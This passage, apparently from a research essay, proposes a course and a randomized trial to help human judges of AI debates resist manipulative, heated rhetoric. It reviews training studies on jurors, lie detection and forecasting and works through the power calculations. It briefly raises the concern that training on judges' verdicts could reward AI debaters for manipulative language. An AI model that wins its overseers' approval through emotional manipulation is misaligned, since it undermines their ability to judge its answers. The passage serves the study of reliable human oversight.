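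Whether a debater can effectively answer a charge of fearmongering depends partly on the format. The charge takes one sentence, but a good answer might take most of a 100-word turn that the debater needed for evidence. In Liu and colleagues' debates, the second speaker had the last word, so a charge in that turn would have gone unanswered. In Carro and colleagues' debates, both sides wrote at the same time, so neither could answer the other's final statement. Rahman and colleagues let judges question the debaters, so a judge could ask the accuser which words were manipulative and what those words concealed.

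A debater can be rightly accused of manipulative rhetoric and still have the correct answer. A judge can respond to the accusation by rereading the argument without the disputed wording, which does no harm if the accusation is false. If the judge instead rejects the answer because of the accusation, either debater can mislead them.

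## Designing and testing a course for debate judges

Nobody appears to have tested this training on debate judges yet, so the course and trial proposed below are based on research into training for other kinds of judgment. Researchers have tested such training on jurors, people trying to detect lies, students and forecasters, and could often check whether the trainees judged better or only more harshly.

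### What similar lessons have achieved

Jurors, like debate judges, hear two sides and may receive a warning about evidence that tends to mislead. In 2012 the New Jersey courts issued a detailed instruction on eyewitnesses that explains how memory works and how a police officer can influence a witness's choice from a set of photographs. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested it on 335 people who watched a mock murder trial of about 35 minutes. In some versions of the trial the police had handled the identification well, and in others badly. A good instruction would reduce guilty verdicts mainly when the police had handled it badly.

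The table compares the results with those of an earlier experiment by Pawlenko and colleagues, which Papailiou and colleagues describe. In that experiment, 293 students read a short account of a murder trial, and some also had a 24-slide lesson on judging identifications.

| Instruction | Guilty verdicts, strong identification | Guilty verdicts, weak identification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
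| Standard (2015 experiment) | 26% | 23% | 3 points |
| New Jersey | 12% | 9% | 3 points |
| Standard (slide experiment) | About 30% | About 30% | About 0 |
| Slides | 55% | 16% | 39 points |

The New Jersey instruction more than halved guilty verdicts, whether the identification was strong or weak. The slides instead made jurors more willing to convict on strong evidence and less willing on weak evidence. Both lessons covered what makes an identification reliable, so the form of the teaching may matter, but the two experiments also used different cases and participants.

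The New Jersey result is more typical. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review of early studies in which experts testified about the weaknesses of eyewitness evidence. The testimony made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 studies, but it made them better at telling strong evidence from weak in only two of the eight studies where this could be measured.

Lessons on detecting lies have a similar weakness, in that they do little to help people recognize truths. Untrained people correctly classify 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths, according to *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006). Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) combined 30 studies in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* and found that training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. Accuracy improved by 0.42 standard deviations on lies but only 0.06 on truths.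 When a lesson taught signs of truthfulness instead, only accuracy on truths improved. A course for judges should therefore teach what a sound argument looks like as well as what manipulation looks like.

People who learn to recognize bad arguments do not necessarily reach better verdicts. Hruschka and Appel (2023), in *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, gave 58 German students a half-hour lesson on five fallacies, such as misrepresenting an opponent's argument. Another 58 had a lesson of similar length on fake news. A week later, the first group did much better on a test of fallacies (d = 1.07), but was no better at telling real news from fake (0.16 against 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1). Both lessons may have helped students judge news, since there was no untrained group for comparison. The fallacy test also gave no marks for accepting sound arguments, so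 part of the large effect may come from students becoming more suspicious of arguments in general.

The most encouraging evidence comes from forecasting. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers in four yearly tournaments to a lesson of under an hour or to no lesson. The lesson taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average independent evidence and update their estimates. All the volunteers then estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test. Over the following months, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 12 percent better than untrained forecasters'. The reported averages imply effects of about 0.5 standard deviations in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 0.3 in the last two.

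Both groups of forecasters could see their scores, so feedback alone cannot explain the difference. However, the analysis covered only people who had attempted more than 30 questions. If the lesson affected who carried on, the comparison loses some of the fairness that random assignment provided. The forecasters also did not face an opponent trying to mislead them. Debate judges can borrow the emphasis on a procedure. After reviewing earlier research, Chang and colleagues conclude that merely telling people about their biases is the cheapest way to correct them and probably the least effective.

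### The proposed course

The course would take about two hours, split over two days. The first 20 minutes would cover four techniques: outrage that goes beyond the facts, scapegoating, personal attacks and false dichotomies. A longer list would take more time, and debaters could still switch to a technique that is not on it. For each technique, the trainer would show a manipulative speech and an honest one on the same subject, and explain what makes the honest one acceptable.

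Trainees would spend the remaining time on whole debates with known answers. For each debate, they would:

1. Read both sides to the end.
2. Restate each side's case in two or three neutral sentences, including any claim that somebody acted wrongly.
3. Write down the evidence for each reason and whether the other side answered it.
4. Choose a winner and state the probability that the choice is right.
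5. See the correct answer, followed by an explanation of which passages were manipulative and which were only angry.

Suppose a debater writes, "They let our children drink poison for three months while they counted the savings." A neutral version is that the water company knew about the lead for three months before telling parents, that it saved money by waiting, and that this was wrong. The dates support the first claim, but nothing supports the second, so the judge should ignore the second unless the debater produces evidence for it. The third is a moral judgment, which the judge should consider based on the facts that remain. Restating the sentence separates these claims, whereas labelling it "outrage" might lead the judge to dismiss all three.

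The evidence for having judges restate heated arguments is indirect. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* describes experiments in which gruesome colour photographs led mock jurors to give more guilty verdicts through disgust, but the same photographs in black and white did not. The colour photographs also made jurors less sensitive to the strength of the defence's evidence. This suggests that removing emotional presentation while keeping the information can help. But the experimenters altered the photographs for the jurors, whereas debate judges would have to read the heated version before rewriting it. Judges might also write a weaker summary for the side they dislike. And in the chatbot experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, making people write a reply after each warning brought no clear benefit.

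*Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) concludes that instructions to disregard evidence work better when jurors hear a reason for them and when they come at the end of a trial. Debate judges should therefore do the restating just before their verdict, on the form where they record it, and the form should include a sentence explaining the purpose.

The heated speaker should be right in half of the practice debates, so that trainees who always vote against heated speakers score no better than chance. About a third of the heated speeches should express justified anger. In a few debates, one side should falsely accuse the other of manipulation, and the feedback should explain why the accusation doesn't weaken the accused side's evidence. Trainees would take a short booster session with new examples about ten days later.

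### A trial with known answers

To test the course, researchers would randomly assign judges to take either it or an equally long course on an unrelated subject, such as the history of mapmaking. The unrelated course should also include exercises with feedback, so that both groups start the test equally tired and equally familiar with the site. Everyone would then judge the same kinds of new debates, without feedback.

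Carro and colleagues have published a suitable set of questions, with ten pairs of true and false statements on each of ten subjects. Two AI systems could first debate each pair calmly. The researchers would then have each debate rewritten twice, once with only the correct side using heated language and once with only the incorrect side using it, without adding or removing evidence. Two people who don't know which answer is correct should confirm that the reasons are the same in every version. Both sides should write each round at the same time, and the researchers should randomly vary which side appears first. Carro and colleagues took both precautions because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker.

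Each judge would read ten debates, all on different questions. The correct side would use heated language in five and the incorrect side in the other five. In one debate in each set of five, the anger would fit the facts. Judges would give their verdict and a probability before anyone mentioned manipulation.

The main outcome would be the percentage of correct verdicts. The others would be:

- calibration, measured by the Brier score
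- d′ and response bias, calculated from the verdicts
- accuracy in four further debates that use untaught techniques, such as jargon and false authority
- accuracy in ten new debates after 30 days
- recognition of manipulative and honest speeches, tested last

The trial as described would show whether the whole course works, but not whether the lesson on techniques contributes anything. A third group could do the same practice debates with the correct answers as feedback, but without the lesson on techniques or the restating. If this group did as well as the trained group, trainers could drop both.

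A fourth group could skip the course and instead see automatic labels on manipulative passages. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, labels like these worked well against a manipulative chatbot (d = 0.50). Labels don't require judges to train or remember anything, so a course that does no better than labels would be hard to justify. However, judges would depend on the labelling system not to mark honest anger as manipulation.

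### How many judges the trial needs

If untrained judges are right 60 percent of the time, a rise to 65 percent would be worth having. The number of verdicts needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.65, n = 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470.

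That figure assumes every verdict is independent, which would be true if each judge read only one debate. Ten verdicts from the same person provide less information than ten from different people, because some judges are better than others. If the correlation between one judge's verdicts is 0.05, the researchers must multiply the number of verdicts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45. That gives about 2,130 verdicts in each group, from 213 judges.

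A correlation of 0.05 means that judges' long-run accuracy has a standard deviation of about 11 points. It is an assumption, and a pilot study should check it. If the correlation were 0.10, the trial would need about 279 judges in each group. The required number depends even more on the size of the improvement:

| Rise in accuracy | Independent verdicts per group | Judges per group, ten debates each |
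|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | About 350 | About 51 |
| 60% to 65% | About 1,470 | About 213 |
| 60% to 63% | About 4,130 | About 600 |

A five-point rise is a reasonable target. It equals about 0.27 standard deviations of a judge's score on ten debates, slightly less than the smallest forecasting effect. A trial with 50 judges in each group would probably fail to detect a rise of that size.

Judges will also drop out. In the New Jersey experiment, which took about an hour online, 28 percent of those who agreed to take part did not finish. At that rate, the researchers would need to recruit about 590 people to end up with 426. They should compare dropout rates between the two groups, because a demanding course could lead its weakest trainees to quit, which would make the training look more effective than it is. If only half of the judges return after 30 days, the later test could reliably detect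 a difference of about seven points, but not five.

The number of debates also matters, because the course may help in some debates and not in others. Suppose its effect varies between debates with a standard deviation of 10 points. If all judges read from the same 20 debates, the chance of detecting an average improvement of five points across debates in general falls from 80 to about 42 percent. With 100 debates, it is about 69 percent. Researchers should therefore use as many debates as they can and recruit somewhat more than 213 judges per group.

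### Success, mere suspicion and harm

The percentage of correct verdicts can hide a change in how judges respond to heated language. The next table uses invented figures to show five possible results. For d′ and c, siding with the heated speaker counts as a hit when that speaker is right and as a false alarm when that speaker is wrong. A negative c means judges lean towards heated speakers, and a positive c means they lean against them.

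| | Correct when the heated speaker is right | Correct when the heated speaker is wrong | All verdicts correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judges | 68% | 52% | 60% | 0.52 | −0.21 |
| Success | 66% | 64% | 65% | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| Resistance without better judgment | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Mere suspicion | 52% | 68% | 60% | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Harm | 45% | 65% | 55% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

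In this trial, judges who stop responding to heated language don't become more accurate overall. They make fewer mistakes when the heated speaker is wrong but more when the heated speaker is right, because the language no longer pushes them toward the correct answer. Their overall accuracy rises only if they also get better at assessing the arguments.

Resistance would still be useful, because training on the verdicts would no longer reward AI systems for heated language. Researchers should therefore also report the difference between the first two columns. That difference is 16 points among the untrained judges, and a trial with 213 judges in each group could reliably detect a reduction of about eight points.

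The course would succeed if it raised judges' overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount without biasing them against heated speakers. If c rose well above zero while d′ stayed about the same, judges would have become more suspicious but no more discerning. The course would do harm if it lowered overall accuracy or led judges to reject correct answers because the speaker was justifiably angry. Each judge would see only one debate of that last kind, so the trial could detect a drop of about 13 points, but a smaller drop would need a separate test. False charges of manipulation would also need a separate test, in which researchers could insert the charges at random into otherwise identical debates.

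The course could still be useful even if the trial finds no significant effect. The margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 3.5 points, so an observed gain of one point would be compatible with a true gain of four. Before the trial, the researchers should publish their definitions of success and harm and their rules for excluding inattentive judges.

Calibration could worsen even if accuracy improved. A judge who learns that speakers may be manipulative might become less confident in every verdict, including the correct ones, and the Brier score would reflect this. Researchers could also ask about general trust in AI before and after the test, as Orchinik and Rand did.

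### Questions without a known answer

Success in this trial would not show that the course improves verdicts on moral questions, such as whether the company should have told parents before repeating the test. The course could make judges more accurate on scientific questions and still push them towards whichever side sounds calmer on moral ones.

One substitute for accuracy is whether verdicts stay the same when only the wording changes. Researchers could write three versions of a debate with the same reasons in each: one in which both sides are calm, and two in which a different side is heated. Each version would go to different judges. Suppose that 58 percent of untrained judges side with the parents when the parents' debater is heated, and 42 percent when the company's debater is. If the figures for trained judges are 53 and 47 percent, the course has reduced the effect of wording from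 16 percentage points to 6. To detect that reduction, researchers would need about 1,570 verdicts across the two heated versions from trained judges and as many from untrained judges. The judges in the main trial could supply them by reading about eight such debates each.

To detect a shift in values, researchers would need to compare the calm version with a fourth version in which both debaters are heated. If half of all judges side with the parents when both debaters are calm, but only 40 percent of trained judges do so when both are heated, the training may have taught them to discount moral anger.

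Keeping the reasons the same when rewriting arguments is harder on moral questions, because wording can be part of the reason. "The company delayed telling parents" and "the company betrayed parents" report the same event, but the second also makes a moral claim. Supporters of each side should check that the rewritten versions of their own case have lost only the exaggeration.

Researchers also need to change the reasons and check whether verdicts change, since someone who always sides with the company, or who tosses a coin, is unaffected by wording too. They might remove the parents' strongest point, for example that families could have switched to bottled water in January. If trained judges respond to the missing reason at least as much as untrained judges do, and respond less to changes in wording, they are probably paying more attention to the arguments. The juror experiments used the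 same comparison, with strong and weak identifications.

Two other measures don't require a verdict on the moral question. The trainer can quiz judges on the factual claims that debates about values usually contain, such as when the company received the test result. Supporters of each side can also rate the judges' neutral summaries without knowing who wrote them. If the parents' supporters find that trained judges' summaries leave out their main complaint more often than untrained judges' summaries do, the trainer should change how the course teaches restating, even if the verdicts look stable.
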